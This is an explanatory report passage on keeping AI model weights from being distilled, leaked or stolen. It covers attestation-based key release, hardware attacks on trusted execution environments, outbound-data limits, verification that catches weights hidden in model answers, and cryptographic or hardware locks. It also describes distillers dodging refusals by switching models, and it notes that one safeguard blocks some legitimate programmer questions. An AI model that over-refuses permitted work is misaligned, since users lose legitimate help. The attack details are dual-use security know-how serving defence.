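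Refusing to answer is the defense that has most clearly worked. Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable 5, which has strict safeguards on that subject, and eventually gave up. But Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they considered their safeguards weaker. One company's refusal is of limited use if a comparable model will answer. Fable's safeguards also block some legitimate questions from programmers.

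Keeping a model from the general public also seems to protect it from being copied. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use. That may be because a small group of known customers is easier to watch and harder to join with false documents, although Anthropic could have missed a campaign. Restricting access means the company loses most of the people who would pay for the model.

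For models on general sale, access limits mainly affect timing. A distiller can't start before the release, and it then needs time to collect answers and train. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities over time as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better defences could deprive a distiller of new answers to train on and leave its models further behind. They would not weaken a distilled model that has already finished training, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can run it without an account.

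## Keeping weights secret on machines the developer does not own

Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. Developers still put weights on computers they don't own. They rent cloud servers, some customers want a model in their own building, and makers of phone apps install small models on millions of phones. A contract can forbid the computer's owner to copy the weights, but enforcing this technically requires a computer that can run the model without letting its owner read them. Chip makers now sell hardware intended to do this.

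### Leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the web forum 4chan, and the files spread from there. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone close to one.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The files were a quantised version of an older Mistral model, compressed so that each weight took up less space, with some loss of accuracy. Mistral had watermarked the files, but the watermark did not prevent people from running the model.

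The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites these two leaks as permanent losses of models that were among the best of their day, although it considers one of them a debatable example. Nobody is known to have broken any encryption in either case, because the recipients had the weights as ordinary files.

### Models inside phone apps

An app that runs a model on the phone gives every user a copy. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. In 41 per cent of those, the developers had not protected the model, so anyone who unpacked the app could take it. The team then tried fairly simple methods on apps whose developers had encrypted or otherwise protected the model, and extracted it from 66 per cent of them. Most of the extracted models were commercial products for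 tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) automated the work. Its tool extracted and reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 leading Android apps, or 83 per cent. The two studies chose apps and counted success differently, so the higher figure does not show that protection had got worse.

Encryption failed in these apps because the attacker's own device has to decrypt the model before running it. DVD encryption failed for the same reason. A trusted execution environment should prevent the attacker from reading the decrypted model.

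### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with a second factor |
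| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

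Confidential computing means running programs inside trusted execution environments. The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. The specialists agreed much less about the top two security levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible at the time.

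Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that its protections should stop most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim is narrower in that respect. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's second report, in August, again excluded state attackers and added that no leading developer could currently stop them.

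Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet some of its security goals on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that certain commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind less careful companies.

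The August report also gives a reason to expect more attempts at theft. Stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to copy a model through its answers, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies whose computers hold them. Whether or not the accusation in its title is fair, this is true of rented servers as long as the cloud company can read the weights. Confidential computing tries to prevent the company from reading them.

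### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

In the usual design, anyone may copy the encrypted weights, but the developer keeps the key that decrypts them. The design works in seven steps.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key *k* and sends the encrypted files to the machine. The key *k* stays on a key server that the developer controls.
2. The machine's processor sets up a trusted execution environment and loads the program that will run the model. Before the program starts, the processor calculates its fingerprint, *m* = *H*(program). *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number and gives a different number if anyone changes a single character.
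3. The program creates two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key *p* to encrypt a message, but only the matching private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the environment.
4. The key server sends a random number *n*. The chip replies with an attestation, which is the list (*d*, *v*, *m*, *p*, *n*) signed with a key that depends on the chip's root of trust. Here *d* is the chip's identity and *v* is the version of its built-in security software.
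5. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that *n* is the number it has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. Then it compares *d*, *v* and *m* with the developer's policy.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts *k* with *p* and sends it to the machine. Other programs can intercept the message but cannot read it.
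7. The program inside the environment decrypts *k*, uses it to decrypt the weights, and runs the model.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU must also prove its identity and what software it is running before it receives any weights. The main processor and the GPU then encrypt what they send each other, because the connection between them lies outside both chips.

### Attaching a rule to the key

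The developer can write a deployment restriction into the policy at step 5. Under this policy, the server releases *k* only if *d* is on a list *D* of approved chips, *m* is on a list *M* of approved programs, and *v* is at least some minimum version.

The list *D* restricts which chips can run the model. If a customer buys 80 chips for a licensed installation, the developer can list only those 80, and a copy of the encrypted files is then useless on any other chip. The minimum version lets the developer require security updates, since a machine that has not installed them does not get the key the next time it starts.

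The developer can also use the list *M* to keep a safeguard in place on a computer it does not own. Suppose the approved program includes a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The machine's owner could normally delete the filter, as users of open-weight models do, but that would change *m* and the server would refuse the key. The filter still makes the same mistakes as it would on the developer's own servers.

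Location is harder to include because the attestation does not contain it. A developer can limit the list to chips it knows are in a particular building, but the list does not change if somebody moves them.

The developer may also want to withdraw permission. Refusing the key stops a machine only the next time it starts, because a running machine already has the decrypted weights in its memory. To stop a running machine, the approved program would have to ask the server for permission at intervals and shut down if it did not receive it. The owner could not remove this check without changing *m*, but the customer would depend on the developer's server staying online.

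All of these rules depend on the approved program being safe, but an attestation establishes only which program is running. If an approved program lets an administrator save its memory to a disk for troubleshooting, the weights can leak even though every check has passed. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that this kind of hardware protects only the running model. A leaked copy works at full strength anywhere, so they propose adding a lock to the weights themselves.

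### Systems in use

Nvidia first offered confidential computing on a GPU with its H100 chip. Each chip has its own identity key and starts only software that Nvidia has signed. To protect the memory next to the processor, the H100 relies on the sealed package that holds both and on circuits that block outside requests, but it does not encrypt that memory. The next generation, Blackwell, made the feature more useful for large models. On the B300, a customer's protected environment can include several connected GPUs instead of only one, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026).

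In a 2024 article, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI proposed a use for such chips. Developers could encrypt weights for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs, so that only hardware belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. That amounts to the list *D* above. Google took a commercial step in this direction in 2025, when it announced that customers could run its closed Gemini models in their own data centres, on Blackwell machines with confidential computing switched on.

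Most of the well-known systems, however, are designed to protect users' data rather than the developer's weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone checks a server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only a server running software from a public list can read it. Apple publishes that software so that outside researchers can examine it. The protocol is much like the one for protecting weights, but it keeps the user's data secret from Apple, which owns the servers. Google's Private AI Compute has a similar purpose, and Wang and colleagues describe it as running Gemini inside protected environments on Google's own chips. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that also starts from the privacy of users' data, although they note that it can help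 protect weights.

The difference in purpose affects physical security. Apple says it photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and each server has a switch to detect tampering. Apple has an incentive to take these precautions because it wants its customers to trust the servers, while a customer who wants to copy a model has an incentive to undermine them.

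Developers have not moved all of their own work into such environments either. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of using confidential computing throughout research and development among several candidate projects (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). In April, it chose two others.

### The cost in speed

Measurements on recent chips show that encryption barely slows a GPU's calculations themselves, though early users worried that it would make the GPU much slower. *The Serialized Bridge* found that multiplying grids of numbers, the basic operation of a neural network, ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed on a B300 in confidential mode.

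The complete system can still lose considerable performance. In the same study, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, lost about 10 per cent on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 per cent on the much faster B300. The delay comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU. Serving software normally sends data to the GPU while the GPU is still working on something else, but in confidential mode the encrypted transfers have to queue. A faster GPU finishes its work sooner, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data.

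Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report similar losses of 30 to 40 per cent with standard software on another Blackwell chip, the B200. Configuring the software properly cut the loss to between 1 and 3 per cent. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a low loss. But *The Serialized Bridge* traces the losses to the same connection and also recovers speed by changing software.

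*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady performance loss from confidential mode on the older H100 at different levels of demand. The larger of the two models tested also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode than in normal mode.

A company that loses 26 per cent of its output needs about 35 per cent more machines to serve the same customers, which would be a strong reason to leave the protection off, but it would barely notice a 2 per cent loss. If the lower figures hold outside the laboratory, speed is no longer a good argument against encrypting weights in use.

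### Attacks on the hardware

Attackers have found weaknesses in every major type of trusted execution environment. One reason is that protected and unprotected programs share a processor, as noted in *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of attacks that exploit a chip's power controls. Activity in the shared parts can reveal information about the protected program. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk lists attacks of this kind on Intel's and AMD's products in 2023 and 2024, including HyperTheft, which recovered neural network weights.

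Manufacturers can often repair such flaws with an update. The three attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025 are harder to counter because they target the memory modules, which sit outside the processor. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and the memory. The memory traffic is encrypted, but according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current server processors encrypt it deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, exploit this.

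| Attack | Published | What it defeated | Access needed | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Physical | About $50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
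| BadFuse | May 2026 | The root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Software only | None reported |

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments. The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for model weights because it works on the machines that host current GPUs. The researchers recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to prove that it is genuine, from a fully updated machine that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. With this key they could sign attestations for computers with no protection at all. They could also pass off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and run GPU programs outside any protected environment while appearing to run them inside one.

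A key server could not detect such a forgery. The signature at step 5 is genuine, the random number is fresh and the program's fingerprint is on the approved list, so the server would send the key to an ordinary computer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on services that host chatbots and programming notebooks. They did not test a developer's system for releasing weights, and nobody has reported the theft of a commercial language model this way.

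Equipment for watching memory traffic had become much cheaper. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put its price at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and say that a hobbyist could do the same. The cost of their equipment doesn't include the time and skill of a specialist research team, but later attackers can start from what the team published.

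As recently as 2022, *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* observed that most designers did not plan for physical attacks because such attacks took so much skill and money. That was probably reasonable when an attack cost $170,000.

BadFuse needs no device in the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers first used software alone to gain control of the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips, and then used BadFuse to read the secret seed. Each chip derives its attestation keys from this seed and the version number of its security software. Someone who knows the seed can calculate the key for any version, including one that repairs the flaw. An outdated machine can then pass as an updated one, so the minimum-version rule at step 5 would not help against BadFuse.

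### When the owner is the one being restricted

Intel and AMD told the TEE.fail researchers that their products are not meant to defend against physical attacks. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a real fix requires new hardware.

The exclusion makes sense for the market these products serve. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers, other customers on the same machine and perhaps a curious administrator. The cloud company keeps the machine in a guarded building, records who enters, and would lose a lot of business if its staff attached devices to customers' servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that this makes machines in such places more resistant to physical attacks.

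When a restriction applies to the machine's owner, the potential attacker controls the hardware. Suppose a developer lets a foreign company run an encrypted model in its own building, on condition that the company uses only the approved program. The TEE.fail attack requires physical access, control of the operating system and time. The company has all three from the day the server arrives, and the developer has no guards there. The manufacturers' products do not cover physical attacks of this kind, which are the ones this customer is best placed to carry out.

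*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* had already noted in 2019 that users might attack protected environments on their own computers when those environments guard licences or other digital property. The early version of Intel's SGX, for personal computers, was designed to treat memory outside the processor as untrusted, and its encryption changed with every write. Ultra HD Blu-ray software relied on this version until Intel dropped it. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to the weaker encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory, which large models need, instead of 512 megabytes.

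Some operators of blockchain services mistakenly treated unknown machine owners as if they were cloud companies, letting anyone join a network with any machine that could produce a valid attestation. One network, Secret, kept the same master key on every machine, so when Chuang and colleagues extracted it from one machine, they broke the confidentiality of the whole network. A developer that installs one model at a hundred companies has the same exposure. It can give each company a different encryption key, but the decrypted weights are the same everywhere, so their security depends on the least secure site.

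Since the disclosure, several of these services have begun to accept only machines in known data centres, or only individual processors that somebody has confirmed to be in a safe place. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is one published scheme for the first approach. A key server could adopt the same rule, which would stop a thief from using a key extracted from a second-hand processor, because that processor would not be on the list of accepted processors. The rule does not help when the restricted company owns a listed processor. The developer would then have to add cameras, seals or inspections, or keep the machine in a building run by somebody it trusts, which is close to ordinary hosting.

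Releasing keys by attestation protects strongly against an outsider who copies the encrypted files, and usefully against a cloud company's own staff. It makes theft more expensive for a determined owner of the machines, but the published figures suggest that the equipment costs little compared with a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The prospect of a lawsuit would probably still deter most companies, but then much of the protection would come from the contract.

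### Limiting the data that leaves

A different approach accepts that an attacker may reach the decrypted weights and tries to stop the weights from leaving the building. It relies on the weights being much larger than the model's answers. The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte or more, while an answer is usually a few kilobytes of text.

A thief who steals the weights over the network needs at least *S*/*L* days, where *S* is the size of the weights and *L* is the most data that may leave in a day. Suppose a group of servers holds a one-terabyte model and may send out four gigabytes a day, enough for about a million answers of 4,000 characters. The theft would take 250 days even if every outgoing byte carried part of the weights. Quantising the model to a quarter of its size, roughly the reduction that made the leaked Mistral file manageable, would cut this to about 62 days.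 Without the limit, a fast connection could move the whole terabyte in a couple of hours.

Anthropic includes limits of this kind among ten controls on its weights. It says the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect, but does not claim that they prevent it. It also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights and blocks attempts to save them in storage outside its control. At SL4, RAND includes limits enforced by hardware, which an attacker who takes over the software cannot lift. Its specialists argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously disruptive.

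Researchers and engineers move far more data than customers do, which may explain part of that disagreement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) handles this heavier traffic by confining the weights to small "weight enclaves" that contain only the software they need, inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on bandwidth at the edge of each enclave should keep the weights in even if every other measure fails. Anyone who needs to move data between enclaves in amounts above that limit must carry it on encrypted storage devices.

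In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October, its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated ones soon. Anthropic had focused on how much such a network would slow its staff down, and had put less effort into the physical security that should accompany it.

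These network limits protect a data centre whose operator wants them to work. A customer who owns the building can get around them by unplugging the equipment that enforces them or by carrying out a disk, so they help there only if another party controls what leaves the building.

### Checking the answers

A thief who cannot send the weights out as a file might hide them in the model's ordinary answers. Language models choose each word partly at random, so someone who controls the server could choose words that carry a hidden message while the text still reads normally. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose detecting this through inference verification, which checks that an answer is one the model would have produced.

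The check works because a computer's random choices come from a starting number, or seed. A second, trusted computer with the same weights, question and seed can repeat the calculation and compare the results. They will not always match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and may add them in a different order. The checker has to tolerate such differences, and a thief can hide a little information within that tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues therefore measured how much variation is legitimate. They tested their method on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights and concluded that it gives strong protection at little extra cost.

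Verification multiplies the benefit of a limit on outgoing data. In the example above, stealing a quantised model took about 62 days if all the outgoing text could carry weights. If verification limited hidden data to 1 per cent of that text, the theft would take about 17 years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, and a thief who controlled many groups of servers could shorten the time by extracting weights from all of them at once.

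A company that checks its traffic continuously also has to decide when a run of odd answers justifies an alarm. If it repeats an ordinary statistical test every hour, it will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses tests that keep the false-alarm rate under control however often the company checks the results.

By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype running on its live service that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It built this mainly to detect whether an intruder had altered or replaced a model. It also began signing all the text that its models send and receive inside the company, which has caught one very rare and harmless fault. The prototype's technique could also let a regulator confirm that a data centre is running the model it declared, provided that the regulator, or somebody it trusts,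 has a copy of the weights to compare with. It cannot detect a thief who copies the weights from memory and carries them out on a disk, because this does not change the model's answers.

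## Models that work only with a key or on chosen hardware

Anyone who copies decrypted weights has a fully working model, so some researchers have tried to build the restriction into the weights. Without an approved chip or a secret key, a stolen copy would run slowly, answer wrongly or do nothing useful. Researchers have tested these locks mostly on models far smaller than today's leading ones, and further training often weakens or removes the locks.

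### Soft locks: slower or less accurate on other chips

Clifford and colleagues use differences in the shortcuts that AI chips support. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, calculate faster when many of the weights are zero (called sparsity). Chips also differ in the number formats they handle directly, and only two of the ten that Clifford and colleagues compared could work directly with 4-bit whole numbers.

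A soft lock makes a model accurate in one of these forms and inaccurate in another. To create a sparsity lock, the developer trains a finished model a little further to minimise

*L*(*f*(*x*, *p*₁), *y*) + *λ*(*ε* − *L*(*f*(*x*, *p*₂), *y*))²

In this formula, *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is the correct answer. *f*(*x*, *p*) is the model's answer after someone sets a share *p* of its weights to zero, and the loss *L* measures how wrong that answer is. The first term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate at the approved sparsity, *p*₁. The second is smallest when the loss at the forbidden sparsity, *p*₂, equals a high target, *ε*. The number *λ* sets how much the second term counts.

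Clifford and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and the target loss *ε* to 5. Assigning equal probability to ten options gives a loss of about 2.3, so a target of 5 trains the model to be confidently wrong.

| Model and task | Weights set to zero in the forbidden version | Accuracy, approved version | Accuracy, forbidden version | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 kinds of image | 5% | 89% | 22% | 10% |
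| ResNet18, 10 kinds of image | 25% | 93% | 10% | 10% |
| ViT-B, 100 kinds of image | 25% | 93% | 1% | 1% |
| BERT, positive or negative reviews | 25% | 93% | 50% | 50% |

The same method can lock a model to a number format. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 91 to 10 per cent when the researchers converted it from a 16-bit format to 8-bit whole numbers. The lock failed between two 8-bit formats, where ResNet18 scored 47 per cent in the approved format and 41 per cent in the forbidden one. Clifford and colleagues simulated the formats in software, so these results don't show how well the lock would work across real chips.

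Someone without the approved chip can imitate its shortcut in software. Doing so roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. A thief could make up for the lost speed by using twice as many chips, which is a small expense for a valuable model.

Retraining can also remove a soft lock. ResNets locked against having half their weights set to zero regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, though those locked at 5 or 25 per cent did not fully recover. In some set-ups, adding random noise to the weights was enough to restore much of the accuracy. Clifford and colleagues note that retraining needs suitable data and can cost about as much as originally adapting the model to its task. Those requirements would deter a casual user, but retraining is much cheaper than training a leading model from scratch.

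A soft lock restricts a model to certain types of chip, so it cannot block one customer and allow another who owns the same type. If a developer locks a model to a format that the A100 supports, anyone with an A100 can run it, in any country.

### Hard locks: a key taken from the chip

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a number derived from the hardware. The machine stores only the scrambled weights and unscrambles them as it loads the model. Clifford and colleagues propose three sources for this number, which they call a fingerprint:

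- **Clock count.** The program counts the clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, which share a chip design, gave the same count, so this method identifies a family of chips.
- **Rounding.** Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, which leaves characteristic errors. These errors matched on cards of the same model but changed with the software version, so an update could lock out a legitimate customer.
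- **Memory pattern.** When a chip powers up, tiny manufacturing differences make each memory cell tend towards 0 or 1. The resulting pattern can identify a single chip. Engineers call such a feature a physically unclonable function. It needs error correction, because a few cells change from one start to the next.

The strength of a hard lock depends on how many fingerprints an attacker would have to try. A clock count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. On the small test model, trying them all against standard encryption would take one processor less than four days. The memory pattern has more than 256 bits, according to earlier research that Clifford and colleagues cite, so an attacker could not feasibly try every value.

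Clifford and colleagues also tested scrambling methods in which a wrong guess produces plausible-looking weights, so the attacker has to run the model after each guess to see whether it works. With the slowest of these methods, trying every clock count would take about a month, and longer for a larger model.

Their own ratings of the locks are as follows:

| Lock | Effect on other hardware | Cost of breaking it | Cost to approved users |
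|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Slower or less accurate | Moderate | Small |
| Number format | Slower or less accurate | Moderate | Small |
| Clock count | No useful accuracy | High | Moderate |
| Rounding | No useful accuracy | High | Moderate |
| Memory pattern | No useful accuracy | Infeasible | Small |

"High" is a generous rating for the clock count because a search could take only days, although each guess would take more computation with a large model. Approved users face extra overhead only when the model loads, not each time it answers.

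The researchers tested all the scrambling methods on ResNet18, which has just over ten million weights. It scored 95.4 per cent with the correct fingerprint and 10 per cent with a wrong one, which is the same as guessing.

These ratings apply to an attacker who has the locked weights but not the approved hardware. They don't cover someone with physical access to an approved machine, which has to hold the unscrambled weights while it runs the model. A hard lock could therefore protect a hospital's diagnostic model from an outsider who copies the files, but it offers little protection against the hospital. Clifford and colleagues don't consider any of the locks secure alone. They see them as an addition to encryption and trusted execution environments, and as an option for chips without such protection.

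### Networks that need a secret key

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava published a design called hardware-protected neural networks (HPNN) in 2020. According to Clifford and colleagues, its training method depends on a secret key stored in a trusted chip, and only a chip with that key can run the finished model correctly. Someone who copied the weights while the model was running should therefore still need the key. But the developer has to plan for the lock before training, so HPNN is hard to apply to an existing model.

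AdaLoc, by Wang and colleagues, works on models that are already trained. It ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and removes the top 5 per cent. The removed weights are the key, and putting them back restores the model. Without them, BERT's accuracy at sorting news stories into four categories fell from 87.2 to 25.3 per cent, about the same as guessing.

Wang and colleagues designed AdaLoc to keep a model locked after its owner updates it. In one test they locked a ResNet-152 image classifier with three earlier methods, then trained it for a new task, sorting images into ten kinds. The training largely undid the locks, and the model scored between 80 and 93 per cent without the key, compared with 94 per cent for authorised users. AdaLoc confines every update to the key weights, and its accuracy without the key stayed at 10 per cent. Authorised users scored slightly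 lower with AdaLoc, at 91 per cent instead of 94.

Wang and colleagues assume a thief who has all the locked weights, knows the model's design and can retrain it, but cannot break into the place where the key is stored. With up to 20 per cent of the relevant data, retraining raised accuracy to at most 26.6 per cent when there were ten kinds of image and 6.1 per cent when there were a hundred. This lock resisted retraining much better than the earlier ones. But they did not test an attacker who exploits the rule for choosing the key, and they tested only models that sort images or text into categories, not models that generate text.

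A key of this kind may also be too large for some devices. Wang and colleagues note that protected memory on devices with Arm chips is typically around 10 megabytes. At one byte per weight, that is enough for 5 per cent of a model with 200 million weights. At the same proportion, the key for a trillion-weight model would be 50 gigabytes and would need a server's protected memory. People with physical access to servers have already broken into that kind of memory.

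### Models that work only on approved data

Non-transferable learning restricts the data a model can handle rather than the machine it runs on. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Non-Transferable Learning* that a company could train a recommendation system on data from adults and keep it from working for teenagers. This comes closer to restricting a model by purpose than any hardware lock does.

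The basic method minimises *L*ₛ − min(*β*, *αL*ₐ), where *L*ₛ is the model's error on approved data and *L*ₐ its error on other data. Because *L*ₐ is subtracted, training rewards the model for getting other data wrong. The factor *α* scales that reward, and the cap *β* keeps it from overwhelming the rest of the training. The full version also pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of data apart, which makes it harder to restore performance on other data by retraining only the last layer.

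The researchers also trained image classifiers to work only on pictures carrying a faint pattern. With the pattern, the classifiers correctly identified 89 to 99 per cent of handwritten and printed digits from the approved collection. On other images, their average accuracy was between 9 and 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The pattern works as a key, but the researchers did not try to make it hard to forge.

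Wang, Xu and colleagues reported that their lock withstood six methods for removing watermarks. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) later reported less favourable results in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, after trying 15 attacks on five such locks with a VGG-13 image classifier. The table gives the accuracy on forbidden data before and after the most effective retraining of each kind. A model without a lock scored 65.7 per cent.

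| Method | With the lock | After retraining on approved data | After retraining on forbidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL (the 2021 method) | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% |

Ordinary retraining on approved data did little against most of the locks. The third column shows results from an attack designed for this kind of lock. Earlier tests probably looked so good because they didn't use such an attack. SOPHON was meant to resist retraining on forbidden data, yet it ended with the highest accuracy in the table. The attackers used a single gaming graphics card and a tenth as much data as the original training set.

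The locks can also make a model less accurate on approved data. On DomainNet, a more difficult collection of images, the 2021 method reduced this accuracy from 45.6 to 7.6 per cent.

### Permission for each question

Cheng and colleagues propose OML, a scheme for models that people can download but run only with the owner's permission. Each question requires a new permission. The user's computer calculates a short code *h*(*x*) from the question *x* and sends it to the owner. The owner returns a token, *σ*(*h*(*x*), *k*), that depends on the code and the owner's secret key *k*. The model should answer well only if the token matches the question. If *h* is a hash function, the owner can issue the token without seeing the question.

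Cheng and colleagues assume an adversary who can inspect and change every part of the model and obtain tokens for a limited number of questions. OML must prevent this adversary from forging a token for a new question and from building a version of the model that needs no token. The adversary could easily delete a separate permission check, so OML has to mix the check into the model's own calculations.

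Software obfuscation, which rearranges a program to make it hard to understand, can do this with almost no loss of speed, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. Fully homomorphic encryption offers much stronger protection. It lets the user's computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. However, it often makes the calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes one second could take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

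Restricting a model by purpose would be hard even with a perfect version of OML. If the owner receives only a hash of each question, they can limit who asks and how often, but cannot tell what is being asked. If the owner requires the question itself, they can apply a filter, but a user such as a hospital would then have to disclose data it wanted to keep on its own computers. Either way, the model stops working for everyone if the owner's service shuts down.

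### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

Ideal obfuscation would ensure that someone with a program's code could learn no more from it than someone who could only give the program inputs and see its outputs. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program.

Their proof uses a program that, in simplified form, contains a hidden password and a secret, and returns the secret to anyone who enters the password. The program also accepts the code of another program and runs it on the password. If that code returns the secret, the original program does too. Anyone with a copy can therefore obtain the secret by entering the program's own code, however thoroughly it has been scrambled. Someone who can only give the program inputs and see its outputs doesn't have that code, and cannot write a program that passes the test without already knowing the password or the secret.

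The proof rules out a universal method, but it leaves open whether some narrower method could hide a particular neural network.

Cryptographers have also studied a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same answer to every input, no practical test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. This does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, because if every program that does a certain job reveals a secret, the obfuscated version will too.

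Cheng and colleagues argue that indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough to build OML. They compare a model that has a separate permission check with one that has the check spread through its calculations. Because nobody could tell the obfuscated versions apart, a method that removed the check from one would also work on the other. They conclude that no such method exists, but they assume that nobody could remove the check from the second model, which is what they needed to prove.

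Indistinguishability obfuscation is also far too slow for this use. Cheng and colleagues describe severe problems with its speed and scalability, and treat it as a theoretical reference point rather than a practical recommendation. A model with 7 billion weights does roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token it generates, and obfuscation would replace them with cryptographic calculations that need much more computation.

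### Fingerprints that reveal unlicensed use

OML 1.0, the version of OML that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, aims to detect breaches rather than prevent them. The owner fingerprints the model by training it to give secret replies to secret questions. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, pays a deposit and agrees to report every use. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask some of the secret questions. If the service gives a secret reply and the company has not reported that use, the company loses its deposit.

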